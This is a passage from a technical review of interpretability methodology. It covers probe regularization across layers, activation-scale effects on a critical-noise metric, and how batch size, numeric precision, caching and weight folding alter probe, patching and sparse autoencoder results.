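| 1 | 0.480 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.773 | 0.788 |
| 100 (weakest penalty) | 0.460 | 0.772 | 0.784 |

Accuracy rises by 0.29 to 0.32 from layer 8 to layer 9 at every penalty setting. Even with the best penalty for layer 8 and the worst for layer 9, the accuracies are 0.483 and 0.771. The penalties span a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to a factor of 100 in activation size, so a difference in scale between the two layers is very unlikely to explain the rise.

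Smaller differences between layers are less reliable. Layer 10 beats layer 9 by about two points at $C=1$, but layer 9 is slightly ahead at $C=0.01$. Anyone naming the best layer should check whether the answer depends on the penalty.

### Relative penalties and standardized inputs

One remedy is to scale the penalty with the layer. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to read how often a target item occurred in a list of 256 items. They set

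$$\lambda=\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance along the layer's PC1. Multiplying the activations by $c$ multiplies $\lambda_{\max}$ and every other variance by $c^2$, so a given $\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}$ shrinks the weights by the same proportion as before. For each of 37 places in the residual stream, they tried zero and 33 values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}$ from $10^{-12}$ to $10^4$, and chose the place and the penalty together on validation prompts.

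In all three runs, the selected setting was the output of the first block with a penalty of $\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}=10^{-7}$. The probes gave the exact count for 67% of held-out prompts. This task needs a weak penalty because large counts that differ by one have similar activations, so the probe needs large weights to tell them apart. In a further sweep at the same layer, accuracy peaked at 67.1% with a weight vector of length 2,341. Removing the penalty raised the length to 3,440 and lowered accuracy to 63.3%.

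Because the penalty is tied to PC1, an outlier PC1 increases the penalty on every other direction. If two layers are identical except that PC1 has 100 times as much variance in one of them, the same $\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}$ penalizes the other directions 100 times more strongly in that layer. Choosing $\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}$ separately for each layer from a wide grid largely avoids this problem. Shaffy and colleagues also read only the last token of each prompt, which excludes massive activations at the opening token.

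Standardizing the inputs, as Jiang did, is more common. The effect of the penalty then doesn't depend on the layer's overall scale or on a single outlier dimension, though correlated dimensions can still together produce a dominant PC1. The means and standard deviations should come from the training examples only, or information about the test set leaks into the probe.

Standardization causes trouble if the researcher later wants the probe's direction in the original activations. The probe's score is

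$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,x_i+\text{constant},$$

so the weight on each original coordinate is $w_i/\sigma_i$, which is large for coordinates that barely vary. Take two coordinates with equal weights after standardization and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. In the original space, the second coordinate makes up 99.99% of the direction's squared length.

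Removing a probe direction from a model may have no effect because the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang therefore compares the variation along each probe direction with that along random directions, and disregards the result of removing a single direction if the ratio is below 3. Most directions were well above this threshold. One exception came from Mamba-130M, a language model with a recurrent design instead of attention, which Jiang had fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The model's activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. When Jiang removed about 255 directions, found by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction, the model lost 89% of its accuracy above chance. Removing 256 random directions led to a loss of about 1%.

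### The last layer after its final normalization

Most transformers normalize the residual stream once more after the last block, and some software returns this normalized vector as the last layer. In the standard implementation of GPT-NeoX, the architecture used by the Pythia models, the option to output all hidden states returns the stream before each block and after the final normalization. Shaffy and colleagues point out that `last_hidden_state` in Hugging Face's library is also normalized, and they took their last-layer activations directly from the last block.

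A layer-by-layer plot of this output therefore mixes raw and normalized vectors, as in Wang's effective-rank comparison. With a fixed penalty or a fixed amount of noise, the last layer can then seem suddenly better or worse, although the model has only rescaled its vectors.

Jiang had to drop a comparison at the last block of Pythia-160M because the probe had read the normalized vector while the intervention changed the unnormalized one. A similar error can occur in Mamba, where each block returns its own output separately from the running total, which doesn't yet include that output. Storing only the total therefore gives the stream as it was one block earlier, with a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the model and over 0.90 at either end. Recording the sum directly after each block avoids both errors.

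### Critical noise

Probe accuracy also often reaches its ceiling and stops distinguishing between layers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 95% by training step 4,000 and barely changed up to step 36,000, the last step studied.

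To find differences that accuracy misses, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much noise each probe could tolerate:

1. Average each sentence's activation vectors over its tokens and train a linear probe at every layer, without a weight penalty.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the test activations.
3. Run the same probe on the noisy activations, without retraining it.
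4. Repeat with larger $\sigma$ until accuracy falls below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

The *critical noise* is the smallest tested level that brings accuracy below this threshold:

$$\sigma^*=\min\{\sigma\in S : A(\sigma)<0.6\}$$

$A(\sigma)$ is probe accuracy at noise level $\sigma$, and the noise levels $S$ are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A probe whose accuracy never falls below 0.6 gets a critical noise of 100. A probe already below 0.6 without noise gets 0.1, so part of the early rise in critical noise only reflects probes becoming accurate.

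Noise affects a linear probe's prediction only through its component at right angles to the probe's boundary, which has standard deviation $\sigma$. An example on the correct side of the boundary, at distance $m$, stays there with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example is on the correct side at a distance of 1, accuracy falls to 0.6 at $\sigma\approx4$. Multiplying all activations by eight increases the distance to 8, so the layer tolerates eight times as much noise ($\sigma\approx32$) before accuracy falls to 0.6, even though its examples are no better separated relative to their size.

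The coarse grid also adds error. On it, these two layers would score 10 and 100, a ratio of 10 instead of 8. Reblitz-Richardson's first grid stopped at 10, so both layers would have scored 10.

### Depth and training time in OLMo-2

In OLMo-2 1B, the RMS grows from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones, and reaches 1.66 in the last layer. Raw critical noise also rises steeply with depth, averaging 3 in the early layers, 10 in the middle and 44 in the late ones at step 10,000. Raw critical noise falls over training after accuracy has levelled off. Taken at face value, these results mean that late layers encode the distinction far more robustly, and that its encoding becomes more fragile as training continues.

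Reblitz-Richardson tested this by rescaling the activations at each layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1, retraining the probes, and adding noise on the new scale. The analysis also included harder sentence pairs, in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone.

| Measure | Raw noise | After RMS normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Late-to-early ratio, largest | 14.7 | 3.1 |
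| Late-to-early ratio, step 36,000 | 7.1 | about 2 |
| Average critical noise, step 4,000 to 36,000 | 18.3 → 4.7 | 13.8 → 15.0 |
| Same average after accuracy levels off, harder pairs | 6.6 → 1.8 | 4.1 → 5.9 |

A normalized critical noise of 14 means the noise is 14 times as large as the typical coordinate. A probe can tolerate this much noise because it combines evidence from many coordinates, and only the noise along one direction affects its score.

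With normalization, the ratio of late-layer to early-layer scores shrinks from 7–15 to about 2. The ordering is also unreliable, since at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer rank late, middle, early from highest to lowest. Nor does the score still decline over training. On the harder pairs it rises by over 40%, although Reblitz-Richardson describes it as flat.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds doesn't catch this kind of error. Reblitz-Richardson measured the raw decline on the harder pairs with four ways of splitting the data. The drop was 2.19, which met the criterion set in advance: at least 1.0 and larger than the variation between splits. One proposed explanation was that the model's grasp of moral context becomes more brittle as training continues on unrelated text, but the normalized score didn't decline, so there is no such effect to explain.

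Comparisons between checkpoints need correcting for activation scale, as comparisons between layers do, although the paper concludes that comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer is safe. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell in all three groups of layers, including from 8.6 to 1.4 in the early layers. Dividing by each layer's RMS removed this decline, so the RMS must also have fallen during training.

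Some of the change after normalizing and retraining could come from better-trained probes in early layers rather than from the rescaled noise. The probes trained for 50 passes over the data with a fixed learning rate, which may leave a probe on very small activations further from its best solution. Applying rescaled noise to the original probes would separate the two effects.

A larger model, OLMo-3 7B, shows the same rise with depth in raw units, from 2.0 in early layers to 6.2 in middle layers and 10.0 in late layers. This result has no normalized counterpart and has not been tested. It also comes from the short grid, which caps the late-layer value at 10.0.

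### Three fine-tuned copies of one model

Critical noise also separated models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of OLMo-2 1B from step 1,000, one on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", one on fables and fairy tales, and one on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 0.750, 0.740 and 0.750, respectively. Average critical noise was 5.63 for the moral statements, 7.38 for the fables and 6.94 for Darwin, so the model trained on moral statements appeared more fragile than the other two.

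The paper at first treated this comparison as safe because it is between the same layers of models trained from the same checkpoint. A later addition reports that the models differ in scale. The average RMS was 2.21 in the model trained on moral statements and 2.42 and 2.45 in the other two, a difference of about 10% that rose to 15–20% in deep layers. Other passages still describe the scales as nearly identical.

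Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the comparison, calculating critical noise exactly instead of estimating it from a grid of five noise levels. The calculation uses the test examples' distances from the probe's boundary to find the noise level at which accuracy reaches the threshold, so it has no cap. On the old grid, most layers were at the cap, and normalizing had reversed the result. The reversal disappeared with the exact calculation.

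| Measure | Moral statements | Other two models | Gap to fables (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critical noise, raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 | 1.34 (0.24 to 2.47) |
| Exact critical noise, RMS-normalized | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 | 0.44 (0.01 to 0.91) |

After normalization, the model trained on moral statements is still the most fragile, but the interval barely excludes zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that normalization removes about two-thirds of the raw gap, reducing it from 1.34 to 0.44.

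That figure overstates the effect of the correction because the two gaps are in different units. The raw gap is in activation units, and the normalized gap is in multiples of an RMS of about 2.3. If all three models had this RMS, the change of units alone would turn a raw gap of 1.34 into 0.58. In percentages, which are easier to compare, the moral-statement model tolerates 29% and 37% less noise than the other two before normalization, and 22% and 27% less after it. The gap therefore keeps its direction and most of its relative size, but the evidence that it isn't zero becomes weak. The paper also leaves fine-tuning with several random seeds to later work, so the gap may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

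### What RMS normalization leaves uncorrected

Dividing by the RMS equalizes the total size of the activations but not how their variance is spread over directions. The added noise is equally strong in every direction, so it can still affect two layers differently if one has most of its variance in a few directions and the other spreads it evenly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't interpret the remaining ratio of 2 as a real difference in robustness. Establishing one would require a control such as adding more noise in the directions where each layer's activations vary more. The paper did not run this control.

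RMS normalization can even create a difference in noise tolerance. If a layer has 1,000 dimensions, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its RMS is 1. If one dimension is then fixed at 314 for every input and the other 999 are unchanged, a probe can separate the examples as well as before, but the RMS rises to about 10. Normalizing divides every activation by 10, so the critical noise falls to a tenth of its previous value. Without normalization, the critical noise would correctly have stayed the same.

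As with cosine similarity, centering first fixes this only if the outlier is constant, while standardizing each dimension also works if it varies. Averaging over tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson did, causes another problem in models with massive activations. If the opening token of a 10-token sentence has a value of 2,600 in one dimension, it adds 260 to the sentence's average in that dimension. Leaving the opening token out of the average would remove that contribution.

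The right unit for the noise depends on the question. Raw noise is appropriate when the disturbance has the same absolute size at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson mentions adversarial attacks and the stability of a representation under fine-tuning as examples. A late layer with large activations withstands such a disturbance better, and dividing by the RMS would hide that. Relative noise is a better model for disturbances that grow with the activations, such as rounding errors. Claims about how well a layer separates two classes also need relative noise, ideally adjusted for the shape of the variance.

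### Whether the model uses the probe's direction

A probe can be accurate and stable even if its direction is one the model does not use. Emneby and colleagues found that the L2 penalty has a large influence on whether this happens. They trained least-squares probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, then tested each probe's direction by intervention. As the model completed a sentence giving a person's birth year, they inserted the component along the probe's direction from another person's activation and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's.

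For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by training directly on the results of such interventions.

| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

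The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best on its training data, but its direction had no useful effect on the model. Its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The penalized probe nearly halved this error. Emneby and colleagues used interventions only to choose among about a dozen penalties, not to train the probe.

The formula for the weights explains the failure. Suppose a direction has nothing to do with birth year. In a sample of $n$ people, chance still gives it a covariance with the target of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, dividing by the variance gives a weight of about

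$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero. With $n=8{,}000$ and $\sigma_f=1$, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 gets a weight of about 0.001, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. With thousands of such directions, the probe ends up pointing mostly along noise. A penalty keeps the denominator from approaching zero.

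Testing on new data would have shown that the unpenalized Llama probe was overfitted. On an 80/20 split of the examples, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalized probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But this test doesn't always identify probes whose directions have little effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. There, the unpenalized probe had less than a tenth of the penalized probe's error on new data, and its direction still had almost no effect on the output. Low-variance directions can evidently carry information about the target that generalizes to new data but that the model doesn't use.

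In both models, the intervention error fell as the penalty $\lambda$ increased and then rose again. The penalty does not simply favour the direction with the most variance. The probe gave little weight to Llama's PC1, although its variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times that of the best probe's direction. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the probe approaches the direction of greatest covariance with the target, so a PC1 unrelated to the target gets no weight, however large its variance.

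The best penalty for Llama corresponds to $\lambda=1.25$ in the notation used here, which halves the weight of a direction with a variance of 1.25. In a layer with activations eight times smaller, variances are 64 times smaller, so the same $\lambda$ would halve the weight of directions that had a variance of 80 at the original scale, and would probably be far too strong. Comparing probe directions across layers therefore requires a separate penalty for each layer, which Emneby and colleagues chose when they looked for the layer where interventions worked best. Their evidence comes from probes that predict numbers, in one large language model and one toy model. Most probes in interpretability are classifiers, and no one has yet done the equivalent test for those.

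High accuracy at a layer also doesn't mean the model depends most on that layer. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track bracket depth and, at each layer, removed the single direction the probe had found. The probe was most accurate (98.8%) at layer 11, the last layer. Removing the direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the model's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, though this varied widely between training runs. In Mamba-130M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 23 and the damage from removal peaked at layer 19.

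Removing a probe's direction measures how sensitive the model is to losing that direction, not whether it needs the information. In Jiang's small models, a new probe trained after the removal was as accurate as the old one in nearly every case, so the information remained in other directions. Several layers of these models also tied at 100% probe accuracy on bracket depth, which made the choice of "best" layer arbitrary. In a small Mamba model, the selected layer was 2 or 3 depending on the random seed. Removing the probe's direction reduced the accuracy above chance by 12–14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other, so the apparent variation between models came from the choice of layer.

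## Probes run under different batch sizes and number formats

Reblitz-Richardson added noise to activations on purpose, but rounding also adds a little noise every time a model runs. This noise matters when someone trains a probe on activations from one set-up and uses it in another, for instance to monitor a deployed model. Khatri (2026) measured the effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* by moving 768 probes between batch sizes and number formats.

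### Why batch size changes an activation

The batch size is the number of texts a GPU processes at once. It shouldn't affect any single text, because the model treats each one separately. But an activation is a sum of thousands of products, and GPU software splits such sums differently for different batch sizes. With rounding, the order of the additions matters. In bf16, for example,

$$(1000+2)+2=1000, \qquad 1000+(2+2)=1004,$$

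because neighbouring bf16 numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart. GPUs usually keep running sums in a finer format than bf16, so real differences are smaller, but they can still tip the final rounding to a neighbouring number. A library's deterministic mode doesn't prevent this. It makes repeated runs identical only if the batch size stays the same.

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The models always chose the top-scoring token. Khatri took activations from four depths in the residual stream, at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks that detected sentiment in film-review sentences or spam in text messages. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one format, then tested it under the other combinations of batch size and format.

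The table shows the median distance between two versions of the same activation vector, as a percentage of its length, at the last prompt token.

| Model | New batch size, fp32 | New batch size, fp16 | New batch size, bf16 | fp32 to bf16, same batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.17% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.13% | 1.0% | 0.85% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | – | 0.49% | 0.44% |

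In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations slightly more than converting the whole model from fp32 to bf16 did. Only the Gemma results show this reliably, because Khatri ran the fp32 versions of the two larger models on a different GPU. Using the same number format as an earlier paper is therefore not enough to reproduce its activations exactly.

The gap between fp16 and bf16 matches fp16's three extra mantissa bits, which make its rounding $2^3=8$ times finer. The measured ratios were 7.8 for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found the same scaling in a model's logits, where the changes had a standard deviation of 1.35 rounding steps in fp16 and 1.34 in bf16. About half of the changes were exactly zero, because the underlying error was smaller than one step.

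Khatri found that the relative disturbance hardly depended on a vector's length, as expected for rounding, and was only 1.6 times as large in the deeper blocks as in block 3. The disturbance was largest in the directions where the activations varied most. Reblitz-Richardson's noise was equally strong in every direction, so critical noise doesn't directly predict how well a probe tolerates rounding.

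Estimates of dimension hardly changed between runs, and the participation ratio usually agreed to within 3%. Lists of nearest neighbours were less stable. When the batch size changed in bf16, a prompt's old and new lists of ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.95.

### Probe verdicts at the prompt

Khatri made 1,392 accuracy comparisons at the last prompt token. Accuracy was identical in 74% of them and never differed by more than 0.47 percentage points, which is five of the 1,066 film-review test sentences.

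A disturbance of this size is too small to erase large differences between layers. On the film reviews, average probe accuracy at the prompt was 75.1% at block 3 and between 89.7% and 90.0% at the three deeper blocks. A new batch size or number format can't account for that rise of almost 15 points, but it could reverse a gap of 0.3 points between two deep layers in a single run.

Khatri also compared the verdicts of probes trained on the last layer in fp32, one example at a time. Between two runs, 0.076% of verdicts at the prompt changed.

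### When the generated text diverges

Many more verdicts changed once the models had generated some text. The next table compares pairs of runs that differ in batch size, number format or both. The fp16 rows exclude Gemma.

| Difference between runs | Verdicts changed at prompt | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs | Verdicts changed at token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
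| Batch size, fp16 | 0.018% | 0.36% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| fp32 and fp16 | 0.012% | 0.36% | 4.7% | 0.72% |
| Batch size, bf16 | 0.143% | 2.05% | 25.1% | 3.63% |
| fp32 and bf16 | 0.117% | 2.57% | 31.7% | 4.37% |
| bf16 and fp16 | 0.102% | 2.85% | 29.7% | 4.05% |

If rounding changes one token, the model reads a different text from then on, and later activations can differ completely. By token 20, 2.8% of all probe verdicts had changed between the two runs. The rate was 0.15% where the runs' texts matched and 12.9% where they had diverged. About a fifth of the texts diverged, and these account for roughly 96% of the changed verdicts. The 0.15% may be too high, because Khatri compared tokens at only four positions, so some texts counted as matching may have differed in between.

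Verdicts changed on between 12.5% and 15.8% of diverged texts for every kind of change in format or batch size. The format and batch size therefore affect how often texts diverge, but have little effect on how often verdicts change once they do. Probes were about as accurate on diverged texts as on matching ones.

In this experiment the correct answer depends only on the prompt, so it stays the same however the model continues. But a probe for harmful content in the model's own output should give different results if one run produces a harmful sentence and the other doesn't.

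### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

In a yes-or-no task, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one. If $a$ verdicts become right and $b$ become wrong among $n$ examples, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \text{share of changed verdicts}=\frac{a+b}{n}.$$

In a test set of 1,066 examples, about 29 verdicts changed, or 2.8%. If each change were equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, the numbers of corrections and new errors would typically differ by about four, which would change accuracy by 0.4 points. Khatri measured an average accuracy change of 0.31 points at token 20, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed.

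Khatri also reports that AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, changed by at most 0.05 points, and concludes that the probe's ranking is intact. But AUROC has the same weakness as accuracy, because examples can swap ranks without changing it. The correlation between the probe's scores in the two runs, which tracks individual examples, fell from 1.000 at the prompt to 0.961 at token 20.

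The model's choice of token is less stable than the probe's verdict. Changing the batch size in bf16 changed 2.1% of first tokens but only 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt, although both depend on activations from the same position. A probe's verdict changes only if the example lies very close to the boundary, and training pushes most examples away from it. A language model, however, chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, and several are often almost equally good continuations. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* points out that rounding often displaces the top token when it leads by a fraction of a logit, but not when it leads by several.

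Khatri recommends either using software that gives the same result at any batch size or recomputing the activations of the finished text under fixed settings before probing. Recomputing removes the rounding differences in the activations, but it can't restore a text that has already diverged.

### Overflow in Gemma 3

Gemma-3-4B failed differently in fp16 because its activations exceeded the format's limit of 65,504 and became infinite. Normalizing such a vector divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN, the code for an undefined result. In Khatri's runs, every logit and every stored activation from block 17 onwards was NaN.

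These activations contain no usable measurement, so the accuracy of a probe trained on them is meaningless. Khatri discarded all 96 such probes and every comparison involving them, leaving 768 of the original 864.

A researcher who looked only at early layers could miss the failure, because block 3 still produced ordinary numbers and the generation code still returned tokens. But the code selected those tokens from undefined logits, so the block 3 activations for the generated text were meaningless too. Checking every layer and the logits for infinite and undefined values would reveal the problem, and changing to bf16 avoids it.

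### Limits of the experiment

Both tasks are fairly easy. At the prompt, the spam probes were 98 to 99% accurate, so few examples lay near the boundary. Probes for deception or misuse have to classify harder cases and often use a strict threshold, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. Batches of 4 to 16 texts are also small for a commercial service, and larger batches may use GPU code that adds numbers in another order.

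Llama and Qwen ran on a different GPU in fp32 than in either 16-bit format, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of the GPU from that of the format. The conclusions hold in the comparisons that used a single GPU, where accuracy at the prompt again changed by at most 0.47 points. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so we don't know how much accuracy would vary with a new random seed.

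### Small differences between large numbers

Probes tolerate rounding because they separate groups of activations that lie far apart. Other measurements subtract nearly equal numbers, which removes what the numbers have in common but keeps their rounding errors. Between 64 and 128, bf16 numbers are spaced 0.5 apart. Adding and subtracting four values rounded in that range always gives a multiple of 0.5, so a true difference of 0.1 is lost.

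Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. But the constant can push the logits into a range where bf16 is too coarse to preserve those differences. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this in Pythia-70M, whose logits are near 1,000. Just above 1,024, bf16 numbers are 8 apart, so logits of 1,030 and 1,033 both round to 1,032, and a token that was 20 times as likely as another becomes equally likely. The model's loss rose from 4.55 nats in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16. With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic it was 4.56, so almost all of the increase came from the arithmetic rather than the storage of the weights. Anyone who scores an SAE on this model by added loss should therefore run the model in fp32.

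Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found a comparison between tasks that failed for the same reason. Zhu fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on different tasks and merged them in pairs by adding both sets of weight changes to the original model. To measure how the two changes interact, Zhu combined activations from four versions of the model:

$$I = h^{AB}-h^{A}-h^{B}+h^{0}$$

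Here $h^{AB}$ comes from the merged model, $h^{A}$ and $h^{B}$ from models with one change each, and $h^{0}$ from the original. If the effects of the two changes are additive, $I$ is zero.

Zhu then computed how much of this interaction each block creates. In bf16, the summary score was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in all twelve conditions. Repeating the calculation in fp32 on the same inputs gave values 14 to 23% as large. The bf16 and fp32 vectors also pointed in very different directions, with a median cosine of 0.15 to 0.24. Zhu concludes that 75 to 90% of the bf16 measurement was rounding error, which is about equally large for every task. Two task pairs that had differed by 2 to 15% in bf16 differed by 81 to 90% in fp32.

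Rounding to bf16 can preserve the order of two paired conditions while shrinking the difference between their scores. According to Zhu, the difference survives because the rounding error cancels, which would be true if the error simply added a constant to each score. But if signal and error are vectors in unrelated directions, their lengths combine as $\sqrt{s^2+r^2}$. With a rounding error of $r=0.010$, true signals of 0.0012 and 0.0040, the extremes of Zhu's fp32 results, would measure 0.0101 and 0.0108. A more than threefold gap would shrink to 7%.

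### Rounding floors in activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations with values from another input and measures how the output changes. To test whether two patches interact, researchers compare the outputs with both patches, with each one alone and with neither. Fujisawa studied the rounding error in this calculation in *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026), using Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. The patches changed the model's internal representation of two image regions, and the output was the probability of each colour word.

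Fujisawa used bf16 for two of the matrix products in a single feed-forward block and fp32 almost everywhere else. On 16 sets of artificial images, the typical error in the interaction was about 0.00003, compared with a difference of about 0.000001 between two fp32 versions of the same calculation.

For each image set and output group, Fujisawa asked which of 49 combinations of patch strengths had the strongest interaction. Despite the larger error, bf16 gave the same answer as fp32 in all 80 cases. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the top combination is guaranteed to stay on top when it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, as it did in 75 of the 80 cases. Running the whole model in bf16 would produce larger errors, so this result doesn't establish that bf16 is safe for patching in general.

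Rounding errors can also cancel if the calculation reuses them. Fujisawa's method computes the contribution of each patch once and inserts the same rounded numbers wherever that patch appears. Subtraction then removes the shared error, at least until the next nonlinear step. This cut the mean squared error by 94% compared with rounding each combination separately, for the same nominal amount of computation. Using more accurate arithmetic for every combination reduced the error further and took about as long.

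Even in fp32, rounding error sets a floor on the size of the effects that can be measured. Fujisawa cites Yash Baligar's *Float32-Induced Distortion in Activation Patching* (2026), which identifies such floors in measurements of pairs of patches and recommends checking them in higher precision. Repeating the run can't replace this check, because a deterministic calculation makes the same rounding errors each time.

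The rounding-error floor depends on activation scale. Subtracting fp32 vectors of length $\lVert x\rVert$ can leave an error of around $6\times10^{-8}\lVert x\rVert$, which is 0.00006 for a length of 1,000 and 0.0005 for a length of 8,000. An interaction measured directly in the residual stream could therefore be well above rounding error in an early layer but below it in a late one. No one appears to have rechecked published layer comparisons for this effect.

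Numerical error matters most in the component under study, so using high precision only there can save time. *PAHQ* (2025) applies this to automated circuit discovery, which tests the connections inside a model one at a time to find those that a behaviour depends on, by keeping only the critical attention heads in high precision. It reports about 80% less running time and a slight loss of quality in tests mainly on small models such as GPT-2.

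### Cached keys and values

When a model generates text, it usually stores each token's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use to attend to it. Recomputing them at every step would be mathematically equivalent but would do the additions in a different order. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods in fp16 with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on school math problems.

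The paper reports that all 31,500 pairs of fp16 runs produced different texts. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was above 10. In fp32 it fell to about 0.00000003 and no tokens changed, so the paper attributes the whole effect to fp16 rounding.

The paper's figures don't fully support this. The table comparing fp16 with fp32 shows an fp16 divergence of only about 0.11, with about 1% of tokens changed. The fp32 test therefore removed a small divergence without reproducing the large one. Most pairs of texts in the main experiment also diverged at the first generated token, although the paper reports that both methods gave identical activations for the prompt. Identical activations should produce the same first token when the model always picks the top-scoring one. Some other difference between the two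 generation procedures may have caused the large divergence.

The smaller figures are plausible and fit Khatri's results. Activations recorded during generation may therefore not exactly match those from a single pass over the finished text, even on the same GPU. A study that compares the two should use fp32 or measure this difference first.

### Processing the weights before a study

Some interpretability software also changes a model's weights when it loads them. By default, TransformerLens (2025), a library for recording and editing activations, folds the learned weights of each normalization step into the matrix that follows. If normalization multiplies coordinate $i$ by $g_i$ and the matrix has entries $W_{ij}$, the folded matrix has entries $g_iW_{ij}$. The documentation describes this as leaving the computation unchanged, which is true in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 the software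 rounds each product, with an error of up to about 0.4%. The library logs a warning if someone uses folding in any format less precise than fp32.

Small errors can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their feed-forward networks. A rounding error can change which networks the model selects. For these models, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* suggests skipping weight processing.

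The processing can also affect comparisons in fp32. The older loader centers the weights that write to the residual stream, which subtracts the mean from each vector they write. This doesn't change the output of a model with LayerNorm, but it can change activation norms and cosine similarities. TransformerLens 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. Two papers that used different versions of the library can therefore report different activation norms for the same model and text.

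## Sparse autoencoders trained or applied at low precision

Rounding also affects how an SAE learns. Training can take more than 100,000 steps, and each step starts from numbers that the previous one rounded. Researchers accept this because storing numbers in fewer bits leaves room for a larger dictionary on the same GPU. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (August 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire measured the effect by comparing eleven precision recipes that differ in which numbers they store in fewer bits.

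### What a recipe can round

A training recipe can store the SAE's weights in bf16 instead of fp32, and it can also round the inputs to the matrix products. Training a layer takes three such products, one for the output and two for the gradients. PyTorch's *Quantized Training* describes software that converts their inputs to fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The software can use one scale for a whole matrix ("tensorwise") or one scale per row ("rowwise"), which handles outliers better.

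The optimizer also stores numbers. For every weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In fp32, $m$ and $v$ take up eight bytes per weight. For a dictionary of 1,048,576 features on Gemma-2-2b, that comes to 36 GiB, nearly half the memory of the GPU that Goodfire used.

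*8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) splits these averages into blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that one huge value reduces precision only within its own block. The software expands the averages to 32 bits for each update and then rounds them back to 8 bits. *PowerStep* (2026) cites a language model on which 90% of training runs were unstable with a simpler 8-bit scheme without blocks, compared with none under the block-wise scheme.

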